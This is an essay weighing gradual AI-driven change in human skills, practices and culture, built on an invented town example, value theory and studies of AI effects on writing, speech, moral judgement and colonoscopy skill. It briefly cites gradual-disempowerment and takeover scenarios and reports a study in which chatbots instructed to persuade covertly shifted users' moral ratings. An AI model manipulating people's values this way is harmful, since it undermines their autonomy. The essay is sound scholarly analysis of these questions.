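# How to value gradual AI-driven change in human character and culture

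## The question and the ideas it needs

Gradual AI-driven change in human character and culture occurs when the use of artificial intelligence alters, over years or generations, what people can do, what they do together and what they care about. It can happen without injuring anyone. People who hand a task to an AI system may lose the ability to do it themselves, a shared activity may die out because no new members join, and tastes and loyalties may shift in response. How much such change should count for or against a future, judged as a whole, is a question in moral philosophy that has recently entered the study of AI risk.

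Most scenarios in that field involve a sudden loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment*, argued that small increases in AI capability could also cause people to lose influence, without any AI system seeking power, because machines would become the more competitive option in almost every social role. Their examples include labour, decision-making, artistic creation and companionship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes one route, accumulated delegation, in which each decision to delegate is reasonable but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise goals. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, summarises their cultural part as an influx of AI-generated content that transforms how culture evolves. The main worry in this literature is that humans would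 lose control. Even if they kept it, one could still ask whether they had changed for the better or for the worse.

### The town example

An invented case helps to isolate that question. In the first generation, the people of a town teach their own children, write their own letters, look after their old people and make up songs for weddings and funerals. AI systems then take over all of this in small, sensible steps: a tutor for a child who has fallen behind, a draft of a difficult letter of condolence, a night attendant for a grandmother with dementia, a tune for a party. By the fourth generation, everyone lives longer than their great-grandparents did and reports more satisfaction with life. Nobody can teach, write a letter, tend the frail or compose a song unaided, and nobody misses being able to. The town still elects its council, and the council still decides which systems to pay for,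 but nobody ever decided that the town should end up like this.

Three variants each alter one feature.

- In the **voted town**, the first generation debates the change and votes for it.
- In the **one-year town**, the whole change takes a year, so the people who sang and wrote letters in January can do neither by December, and do not mind.
- In the **replaced town**, the original inhabitants all die, and newcomers who are just like the fourth generation move into their houses.

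All the versions end with the same kind of people living the same kind of life. Anyone who thinks some versions are better than others must therefore care about something besides the end state.

"Gradual" here means drift, a large change reached by small steps without anyone ever choosing the result. This excludes a seizure of power, a collapse and a referendum. "No one dies" means that the change itself kills nobody, whether by accident, attack or neglect. The first generation still dies of the usual causes, and much of the change happens because children never learn what their parents knew. Few individuals lose very much, so it is hard to say who the victim is, if there is one.

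Together, the two conditions put the town outside some official definitions of AI danger. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 gives the same thresholds. The town has no casualties and no incident. This is hardly a fault in a law about catastrophes, but it means the law can't help us judge the town.

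### Capacities, practices and culture

A capacity is something a person is able to do or feel unaided, such as reasoning, composing or consoling. "Unaided" here means that no system does the reasoning or consoling in the person's place. It still allows for some help, since everyone reasons with words learned from other people. Capacities are easy to overlook because what they produce may continue after they are lost. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a student's research essay. Because AI can search, summarise and draft, the finished essay no longer shows whether the student weighed the authority and limits of a source. The fourth generation's letters may likewise be the best the town has ever sent.

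A practice is a shared activity with its own skills and standards, such as a craft, a game or a way of mourning. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the word this use, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains it through his example of a child who learns chess. An adult offers the child candy for playing and more for winning. As long as the child wants only the candy, cheating makes sense. But the child may come to enjoy the particular skills that chess demands, and from then on a win by cheating is worthless. MacIntyre calls candy an external good because people can get it in many other ways, while the goods internal to chess are available only to those who play it.

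A practice also needs a community. Newcomers submit to standards they did not make, learn from people who are better at it, and later teach others and argue about the standards. MacIntyre is vague about what counts as a practice, but he includes chess and farming and excludes tic-tac-toe and planting turnips.

Song-making and the care of the old look like practices in this sense. Much letter-writing is probably closer to planting turnips, which is not one, though letters of condolence belong to a way of mourning. The AI systems can supply the external goods of song, such as a full dance floor or a comforted widow, and may supply more of them than the old singers did. But they cannot give people the internal goods of composing unless those people compose.

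A capacity can outlast the practice it was part of. The last old woman who can make a funeral song still has that capacity after the practice has ended. A practice can also continue among people who mostly lack a related capacity, as when a congregation keeps singing hymns although hardly any of its members could write one.

Culture is broader than either. UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* (2001) defines it as the distinctive spiritual, material, intellectual and emotional features of a society or group, including ways of living together, value systems, traditions and beliefs as well as art and literature. By this definition, nearly any large social change is a cultural change. Philosophers who write about cultural continuity disagree about when such a change is a loss.

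### How a long-term evaluation works

A long-term evaluation is a judgement of how good or bad a whole course of the future would be, over centuries or more. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents such a course as a curve whose height at each moment is the value humanity achieves at that moment. The value of the future is the area under the curve, and the value of changing course is the area between the old curve and the new one. The height could stand for only happiness minus suffering, or it could include art, knowledge and achievement. Ord needs to assume only that it makes sense to add value up and that each contribution to it belongs to a particular time. Two people can accept all of this and still disagree about whether the town's curve went up or down.

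The philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-authors use a simpler tool in Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI. Their two-factor model, which Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets out formally, is

EV ≈ S × F

EV is the expected value of the future. S, for Surviving, is the probability that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe, meaning a near-total loss of the future's value. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if it does. The scale of value runs from 0, for extinction, to 1, for a best feasible future.

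MacAskill and his co-authors illustrate the model with Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, which makes the expected value 0.08. An extra percentage point of Flourishing then adds 0.008, eight times what an extra point of Surviving adds. They prefer to compare proportional progress on each problem. Removing 1% of the 90-point shortfall in Flourishing does 36 times as much good as removing 1% of the 20-point risk of catastrophe. This ratio depends heavily on the inputs, and drops to 1.9 with Surviving at 65% and Flourishing at 50%.

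Humanity can fail at Surviving even if people stay alive. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a takeover by a valueless superintelligence that leaves humans alive counts as such a failure. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) says more generally that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also rejects defining such a catastrophe as human extinction. Formally, though, an event counts against Surviving only if it more or less guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where a best feasible future scores 100%. The change therefore belongs under Flourishing unless the town's course permanently rules out almost everything of value.

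Counting deaths doesn't show how much such a change matters. Suppose the whole world changed as the town did, and this lowered Flourishing from 10% to 9% without killing anyone. Expected value would fall from 0.08 to 0.072. The same loss through Surviving would require the risk of catastrophe to rise from 20% to 28%. But longer and more contented lives might instead raise Flourishing to 11%, an equally large gain. The model can account for either effect, but it doesn't determine which would occur.

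*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which considering only extinction leads to the wrong choice. In it, a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If we ignore other risks and set the value of the future without such a government at 1, preventing extinction adds 0.01, while making the surviving future worse subtracts 0.05. MacAskill and his co-authors stipulate the 5%, so the case is not evidence that losing diversity would reduce value by that much. It shows that a fairly small loss of quality can outweigh a real reduction in extinction risk if the loss lasts.

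*Past and future trajectory changes* lists three conditions for an event to alter the long-term value of the future other than by preventing existential catastrophe: its effects must be extremely long-lasting, it must not have been going to happen a little later anyway, and it must be morally significant. If the town's fifth generation takes up singing again, the fourth generation's silence makes very little difference over a million years. Whether changes like the town's would persist depends partly on lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change, and their moral significance depends on what kind of value the lost things had.

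### Instrumental and final value

A thing has instrumental value if it is a means to something else that is good, and final value if it is good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. At some point the answer has to be that the thing is good for its own sake, which means it has final value.

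If songs matter only because people enjoy hearing them, the town has replaced one means with a better one and lost nothing. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* accepts that people can stop learning many obsolete routines without loss. It also argues that the tool itself depends on some human capacities, so it recommends that institutions check whether junior workers still see hard cases and whether fallback practices remain real. In the town, for example, nobody would be well placed to notice if the AI tutors began to teach badly. This argument for keeping capacities is instrumental. It would not hold if the systems were perfectly reliable, and it doesn't apply to capacities on which no tool depends.

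Many philosophers think that things other than pleasure have final value. G. E. Moore compared a world containing only pleasure with a world that had slightly less pleasure but also contained knowledge, love, enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. He found it absurd to call the first world better. A hedonist, who holds that pleasure alone is good for its own sake, has to call it better. Moore's comparison does not fully apply to the town, because its people may love one another and enjoy beautiful songs as much as anyone ever has. They lack the ability to make the songs, and a further argument is needed to show that this ability has final value too.

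Such an argument might appeal to a practice's history. On the traditional view, a thing's final value, meaning its value for its own sake, depends only on its internal properties. *A Distinction in Value* (1999), by Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, describes a challenge from Christine Korsgaard and others, who hold that final value can also depend on a thing's relations to the world around it. Korsgaard's example is an enamelled frying pan that has final value because of the role it plays in people's lives. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. If they are right, a song that a neighbour made for a particular funeral could have a value that an identical song from a machine would lack. A follower of W. D. Ross would reply that the final value belongs to the fact that the object plays such a role, and that the object itself has none. The dispute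 changes little for the town, since on either account something good could be lost even if the song sounded the same.

### Three complaints about the town

People who feel uneasy about the town may have quite different things in mind.

The **welfare complaint** is that the inhabitants are worse off. The facts of the case seem to count against this, because the inhabitants live longer and say they are more satisfied. Anyone who makes this complaint must hold either that a good life includes things that satisfaction does not measure, or that the reports are misleading. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) gives a reason to think the reports are misleading. Sahoo argues that people notice when they cannot find work, but that cultural displacement is "self-concealing" because culture forms the preferences by which people judge it. The displacement goes deepest where AI systems replace the partners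 with whom people develop and contest their values, as the town's tutors and carers do. This argument is conceptual, and at most it gives a reason to discount contentment as evidence that all is well. The claim that the inhabitants have lost something still needs separate support.

The **loss complaint** is that something valuable has gone, whether or not anyone is worse off without it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* article distinguishes what is good for a person from what is good in itself, using the example of a villain's health, which is good for the villain but may still be a bad thing. Conversely, the end of the town's song-making could be bad in itself even if every inhabitant does well without it.

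The **process complaint** is that the change came about in the wrong way, because nobody chose it or because those who did could not have understood what they were choosing. On Ord's picture, the original town and the voted town may have the same curve. The one-year town's curve differs only during the transition, which is a small part of a long future. Even the replaced town, though terrible for those who die, has much the same area under its curve in the long run if the newcomers' lives are as good and as numerous. So if the vote matters, either it adds value that belongs on the curve, or it matters for a reason other than value. Ord allows for the second possibility, saying that the framework does not cover parts of morality unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms and unbreakable rules.

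Each complaint could be right even if the others are wrong, so each needs its own test. Testing the welfare complaint starts with what is known about how AI use affects people, and with whether an ability matters to someone who no longer needs it. The loss complaint depends on when a person or a culture has ended rather than only changed, and on whether there is reason to keep a valuable thing that something better could replace. The process complaint depends on what makes a change of values legitimate, and on whether people can properly choose, or drift into, a life they cannot yet judge.

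## What AI use is known to change in people and culture

The changes in the town are invented, and evidence about real ones comes mostly from the period since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a system trained to predict how a text continues. Some studies compare texts written with and without AI help. Others look at what people do when they have no AI to help them. These are more direct evidence about people's capacities, because a clerk who writes every letter with a chatbot may still write as well as before, and in the same style, without it.

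### Writing with AI help

Texts tend to become more alike when people use LLMs to write them. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, now published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Most were public writing from 2018 onwards: 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts of computer-science papers. The researchers scored the complexity of each text and calculated the variance of the scores for each month. A low variance means that people write at a similar level of complexity, whether that level is high or low.

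After ChatGPT's release, the variance declined in all three collections. The share of texts that a detector classed as AI-written predicted later falls in variance for the stories and the abstracts, but not for the news articles. This evidence is only suggestive. The abstracts were already becoming more alike before 2022, though more slowly. The test on the Reddit stories used AI shares from up to 20 months earlier, but the data end 24 months after the release, so only the last few months can be compared with a full 20 months of AI shares from after the release.

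The study's best-known figure, a fall in variance of 21–50%, comes from a separate experiment. Sourati and colleagues had three LLMs polish or rephrase 2,000 stories and abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning barely changed, by a standard measure of similarity, but the variance usually fell. In one exception, the variance of the abstracts rose by nearly a quarter when Llama 3 corrected their syntax and grammar. All three models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The experiment also leaves out the writer, who in practice might reject half of the changes.

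Rewriting also removed clues to who had written a text. The researchers trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into groups, to predict an author's traits, and then ran them on LLM-rewritten versions of the same texts. For political affiliation, the accuracy score fell from 0.664 to 0.591, where random guessing would score 0.490. The classifiers also labelled rewritten texts more often as the work of older people, men and Democrats, so the models moved texts towards one sort of writer as well as blurring the differences between writers.

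*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) found a similar effect in an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, wrote alone, while the others saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept or ignore. The suggestions supplied about half of the text in the Indian participants' essays and about two-fifths in the Americans'.

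The AI suggestions made Indian and American texts more similar, raising their similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical. They moved Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, but moved American texts only 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. Both effects are small. The change is clearest in the leave emails, because these contain no cultural references, such as biryani or Bollywood stars, that would identify the writer's background. A classifier could distinguish Indian from American emails 83% of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60% of the time when they had suggestions. Better grammar does not seem to explain this, since the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

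Agarwal and colleagues also compared essays on the same topics. One person writing alone about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while an essay written with AI suggestions described family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". It is much less clear whether the suggestions changed anyone's preferences. The AI always suggested Christmas as the first festival, yet 13.9% of Indian participants chose Christmas with AI and 12.5% chose it without. Only 24 Indians wrote alone, so such a small difference means little.

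In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI suggestions made the vocabulary within each Indian participant's text more varied, up to the American level, which complicates the view that AI makes language more uniform. A group's writing can therefore become richer by one measure while losing what distinguishes it from another group's. Agarwal and colleagues did not test how people wrote after the suggestions stopped, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the participants themselves had changed.

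### Speech when no AI is present

Unscripted speech is better evidence of changes in people, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched podcasts for words typical of ChatGPT. In the current version of the study, which runs to April 2026, they kept only episodes with real exchanges between speakers and used an audio classifier to screen out scripted talk, leaving 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 episodes. To identify the words, they had OpenAI's models edit texts by human authors and checked which words became more common, with "delve" ranking first.

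Counting "delve" before and after November 2022 would not be enough, because words go in and out of fashion anyway. One needs to know how often podcasters would have said it if ChatGPT had never appeared. Yakura and colleagues estimated this with a synthetic control, which builds a stand-in for the missing history out of other words:

1. They assembled a pool of "donor" words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They left out the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since a rise in "delve" might come at the expense of a synonym such as "explore".
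2. From this pool they chose the 100 words whose use had most closely followed that of "delve" over the six years before the release.
3. They found the weighted average of those 100 words that best reproduced the curve for "delve" before the release. No weight could be negative, and the weights had to add up to one.
4. They carried the same average forward past the release. The resulting curve is the synthetic "delve", and its distance from the real one is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

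In symbols, if x₁ₜ to x₁₀₀ₜ are the frequencies of the donor words in month t, the synthetic frequency is

ŷₜ = w₁x₁ₜ + w₂x₂ₜ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ₜ

with the weights w fixed before ChatGPT appeared. A gap might still arise by chance, so the researchers repeated the whole procedure on each donor word as though ChatGPT had favoured that one. None of the 100 produced as large a rise as "delve" did in science and technology podcasts.

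The table gives the average gap between real and synthetic "delve" in two periods.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | Last six months recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise was largest where people probably read the most AI-assisted text. Sports podcasts showed a slight decline even in the earlier period. The later falls are relevant to whether such changes build up.

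The rise extended beyond "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose relative to their synthetic controls after its release, 13 of them clearly, while eight fell, two of them clearly. The favoured words showed no such rise when the researchers repeated the test with earlier, made-up release dates. The method's weakest point is its necessary assumption that ChatGPT did not affect the donor words, which Yakura and colleagues concede they cannot guarantee. The speakers are also a rather unusual group, since they all appear on English-language podcasts.

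A preregistered experiment with 496 people also supports the causal claim. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one word of a pair, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Chance determined which word each person heard, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. How long the effect lasts is unknown because everything happened in one session.

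People often pick up words from each other, and Yakura and colleagues describe AI's effect on word use as comparable in size to that of human conversation. The network is unusual, though, because a handful of AI systems talk with hundreds of millions of people. Early broadcasting was similarly concentrated, but AI systems also reply to their audience. In the researchers' simulation, a well-connected speaker who never changed their word use spread a word much further than an equally inflexible speaker in a random position, and the word reached people who had never had contact with the source. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses its title phrase for culture that machines mediate or generate. Podcasters who say "delve" without thinking about it are a small but well-documented example.

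Saying "delve" instead of "explore" harms nobody, but the finding matters because it shows people picking up a habit from a machine, mostly without noticing. People may pick up words more easily than convictions, so the claim that AI influences what they value needs separate evidence.

### Moral judgement

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot can shift people's moral judgements when instructed to. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who has performed badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the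 first rating was above five and for severity if it was below five. Participants rated the acts again straight afterwards, and 47 did so once more after 14–16 days.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for severity (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Avoided moral matters (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

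Teng and colleagues report these changes as Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations and by convention counts as large above 0.8. Straight after the conversations, d ranged from 0.735 to 1.576. After two weeks it ranged from 1.038 to either 2.069 or 2.269, as the paper gives both figures for the largest effect. These effects are large for a short chat, but the push towards leniency moved people by about half a point out of nine at first and two-thirds of a point later. The shift looks large in standard deviations partly because the participants' average ratings were close together to begin with.

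A more serious problem with the design is regression to the mean. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, because part of the first rating was chance. The persuading chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, as regression would have done anyway. The average rating in the neutral conversations stayed steady, but it started near the middle of the scale, so rises and falls could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that exclude this explanation. A replication that assigned the direction of persuasion at random would be more convincing.

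The effect was also narrow. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers shifted slightly at first, but overall this shift had disappeared two weeks later. Participants may also have noticed the attempt to influence them, even though they rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from these ratings that they didn't notice, but asking them directly, as Yakura and colleagues did about vocabulary, would be a better test.

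The persuading chatbot was instructed to persuade, so the result is evidence of what an operator could do on purpose, and only indirect evidence of what happens when people ask an ordinary assistant for advice. In the town, nobody set out to change anyone's values. An unintended shift in values would require the systems to favour some options by default, as the autocompletion in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment favoured Christmas and pizza.

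### Skill

None of these studies tests whether people have lost skills. Colonoscopy is a good place to test this because doctors perform the same examination with and without AI, and clinics record what the doctors find. The AI marks suspected polyps on the screen as the doctor inspects the bowel. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

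The present argument began with a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it. The 19 doctors were all experienced. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). One possible explanation is that doctors search the picture less actively, since another study found that their eyes travel a shorter distance when the system is on.

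A drop of a fifth in performance is large for three months, and it has other possible explanations. Nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, and the two periods may have differed in season or in the kind of patient. The review found no other direct evidence on what happens to clinicians' skills after exposure to AI.

A larger trial has since produced a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a rougher measure than the adenoma rate. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced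 doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

This is reassuring up to a point. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to reveal a modest loss of skill. The group had also gained well over a year of practice since the first phase, and ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling. AI had not helped the experienced doctors in the first place, and if they paid it little attention, they had little to lose when it was taken away.

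The two studies may also be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, that is reassuring for a hospital that wants its doctors to cope with a broken machine for a month. It is less reassuring for the town, where the systems never go away and conditions are closer to those in the Polish study.

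How people learn with the tool probably matters as well. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained conventionally, and found better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of the AI-trained group. The study included only six doctors, so the result could easily reflect differences between individuals. It is still a useful counterexample to the assumption that help during training must leave people less able afterwards. But all of this work concerns spotting things on a screen, so it is poor evidence about activities such as composing a song or consoling a widow.

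### Do the changes build up?

Drift requires small changes that add up. Sourati and colleagues expect this in writing, because LLMs learn from online text, LLMs write more and more of that text, and each round could narrow the range of writing further. The word "delve" shows that such a loop can break. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then dropped below the level the synthetic control predicted. By then people had learned to recognise the word as a mark of AI writing, and Yakura and colleagues think speakers began to avoid it. OpenAI's models changed too, and GPT-5 uses "delve" less often when it edits scientific abstracts than human authors do.

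The same data contain other signs of resistance. Words that ChatGPT avoids have not become rarer in speech, so the new vocabulary does not appear to have replaced the old. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did not accept nearly nine in ten of the suggestions they saw. Sourati and colleagues propose that editorial standards might explain why AI use did not predict convergence in the news articles.

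But people can only resist changes they notice. "Delve" was conspicuous enough to become a joke, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and are still used more often than predicted. This partly supports Sahoo's claim that cultural displacement is self-concealing, although some of it is noticed and reported in newspapers. Even when a trend reverses, speech doesn't return to how it was. Podcasters who now say "delve" a third less often than they otherwise would are still adjusting their speech to AI, but in the opposite direction.

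All this makes extrapolation risky. Someone who projected the use of "delve" forward from early 2024 would have got the direction wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue that this is a general problem. They think that as AI tools get better at describing a culture, they get worse at predicting where it is going, because the tools now influence the culture too. They compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that a particle's position and momentum can't both be determined precisely. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, whether they predict that culture will decline or that it will be fine without intervention.

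### What the measurements leave open

The podcast study has the longest follow-up after ChatGPT's release, at about three and a half years. Teng and colleagues followed up after two weeks, and the Polish study covered three months on either side of the change. In the town, the loss took four generations. Repeating the same measurements for longer would help, but these studies also differ from the town in whom they observe. Nearly everyone in them learned to speak, write and judge before they had met an LLM, whereas most of the town's loss happens because children never acquire what their parents had. Studies of adults who pick up a new tool can't detect that kind of loss. The doctors who trained with AI are the closest match to the town's children, but there are very few of them.

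The measurements also don't show whether a change is for the worse. Less variance in complexity could mean that muddled writers have become clearer or that distinctive ones have become dull. Sourati and colleagues point out that weaker clues to identity in people's writing would make depression harder to spot, but would also make surveillance and discrimination harder. A participant who judged nepotism more severely after talking to a chatbot may have been too lenient before.

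Colonoscopy is the exception, because everyone agrees that finding adenomas is good. But it is good because it helps patients, who benefit just as much if the machine finds the growth. Detection rates don't show whether the doctors themselves would have lost anything worth having.

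## Does it matter if people lose abilities and practices they no longer need?

The AI systems in the town teach, write letters, tend the frail and compose at least as well as people once did. Whether the fourth generation is still worse off depends on what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Philosophers have several theories of well-being, which imply different answers about the town.

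### What theories of well-being imply

A hedonist would see no loss here, because hedonists value an ability only for the pleasure it brings, and the fourth generation gets plenty of pleasure by other means. A hedonist could regret that nobody in the town now enjoys the absorption of doing a hard thing well, but would have no reason to if the systems supplied something equally enjoyable.

Desire-satisfaction theories, which hold that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want, lead to the same conclusion for a different reason. Nobody in the fourth generation wants to make songs or write letters unaided, so no desire goes unmet. Someone in the second generation who wanted to keep singing but could find nobody to sing with did lose out. Some versions count only the desires people would have if they were fully informed. On these versions, there could still be a loss if the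 inhabitants would want these abilities once they knew what having them is like. Simpler versions count people's actual desires, even if people formed them by adjusting to what was available.

Perfectionism can imply a loss where neither of these theories does. It is the view, with roots in Aristotle, that a good life consists in developing and exercising characteristically human capacities, such as rationality. Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, uses it to explain why achievements are good. She defines an achievement as a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in a product. The product need not be valuable in itself. Merely being on top of Everest has no value, for example, and a helicopter could put people there without any achievement on their part. Climbing is better because difficulty exercises the will, which Bradford counts as a characteristically human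 capacity, and competence exercises reason. Similarly, a father in the town who asks a system for a wedding song gets the song without the achievement of writing it.

Thomas Hurka gives a different reason in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*. He starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people the experience of any life they like. Its users believe they are climbing Everest or curing cancer, but they are doing neither. Hurka thinks they lack a "rational connection to reality", which consists of knowledge and achievement. Achievement here means realising a goal in the world with a justified belief that one would do so. The town's people are not in such a machine, because their grandmothers really are looked after. But Hurka also thinks that achievements are better when they involve many goals that serve one another. As a rough model,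 he gives each goal one unit of value, plus one for every goal achieved as a means to it:

value of a goal = 1 + number of goals beneath it

Suppose a funeral song needs a tune and words. The tune needs a verse and a refrain, and the words need stories about the dead man and some rhymes. The four lowest goals are worth 1 each, the tune and the words 3 each, and the finished song 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would be worth 7. Asking a system for a song achieves a single goal, worth 1.

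The bare count can't be right, because it would make 17 unrelated requests to a system equal to one song. Hurka calls the numbers artificial and suggests refinements, such as giving more value to varied and precise tasks. The case is harder when someone directs AI systems through a project with far more steps than a song, because the model does not determine whose achievements those steps are. It seems reasonable to credit the person with the steps they planned and guided, but not with those they never knew about.

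Neither philosopher implies that people should do everything the hard way. Bradford considers someone who washes clothes on a washboard, and replies that people usually have more valuable achievements to pursue. She also notes that people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily get better bread and beer elsewhere, which suggests that they value difficulty for its own sake. On her account, it matters that people exercise will and reason at something, and making songs is only one way to do that. How much the fourth generation would lose therefore depends on whether it spent the saved time on other difficult things, such as mathematics or mountaineering, or did nothing harder than choose between two drafts.

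More strangely, Bradford's account implies that losing an ability may put more achievements within reach. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, and writing three unaided sentences of condolence could be one for someone who has never written a letter. This is only true if people try, which the people in the town don't do.

Perfectionism has few defenders and many critics, as Bradford acknowledges while defending it in *Problems for Perfectionism* (2016). But someone who rejects it can still think the town has lost something, since objective-list theories simply include achievement among the things that make a life go well.

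### A practice that lost its community

MacIntyre thinks that the goods internal to a practice come only from taking part in it, and that only people with experience of the practice can judge them. He also thinks that when someone excels, everyone in the practice benefits, whereas an external good, such as candy given to a child for playing chess, is gone for everyone else once the child eats it.

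Hobbyists who decompile video games provide a recent test of the distinction. Studios normally sell games as machine code, which people can hardly read, and decompiling means working backwards from it to readable source code. In matching decompilation, the new code must compile into the same machine code as the original. A moderately sized game could take a team years.

Decompilation produces external goods. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) mentions speedrunners who look for time-saving glitches, modders who alter games, and hobbyists who move them to new machines, as well as people who decompile just for the challenge. The internal goods have more to do with understanding. Luke Street, founder of the tracking site decomp.dev, wrote that decompilers love these games and want to understand how they work (quoted in VGC, *One of the biggest game decompilation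 sites is closing*, 2026). Decompilers also have their own idea of cheating. In a statement that Moyse (2026) quotes in *The Community Aspect of Decompilation Has Been Broken*, Street applies the word to code that compiles correctly but that the original developers could not plausibly have written, even though a player would never notice the difference.

On 15 October 2026, Street announced that decomp.dev was closing. Street wrote that AI could speed up decompilation significantly if people guided it and reviewed the code, but that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". Outsiders were copying unfinished projects and finishing them with AI, while contributing little or nothing to the teams that had started them. Others rushed out barely working PC versions of games that volunteers were still decompiling. The site had displayed each project's progress to keep people motivated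 when every fraction of a percent took real effort. Street called progress "a hollow numbers game" now that anyone could pay for AI to produce it. In MacIntyre's terms, the percentage had always been an external good, but for years people could raise it only by practising the craft.

So, roughly speaking, the product survived but the practice did not. Some of the new PC versions are worse, though, because they come from static recompilation. *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) explains that this method translates a game's code without first making it readable, so new features are hard to add. The practice has not ended completely, since Kicevski reports that decomp.dev still tracks existing projects, although it has disabled its public index and stopped accepting new ones.

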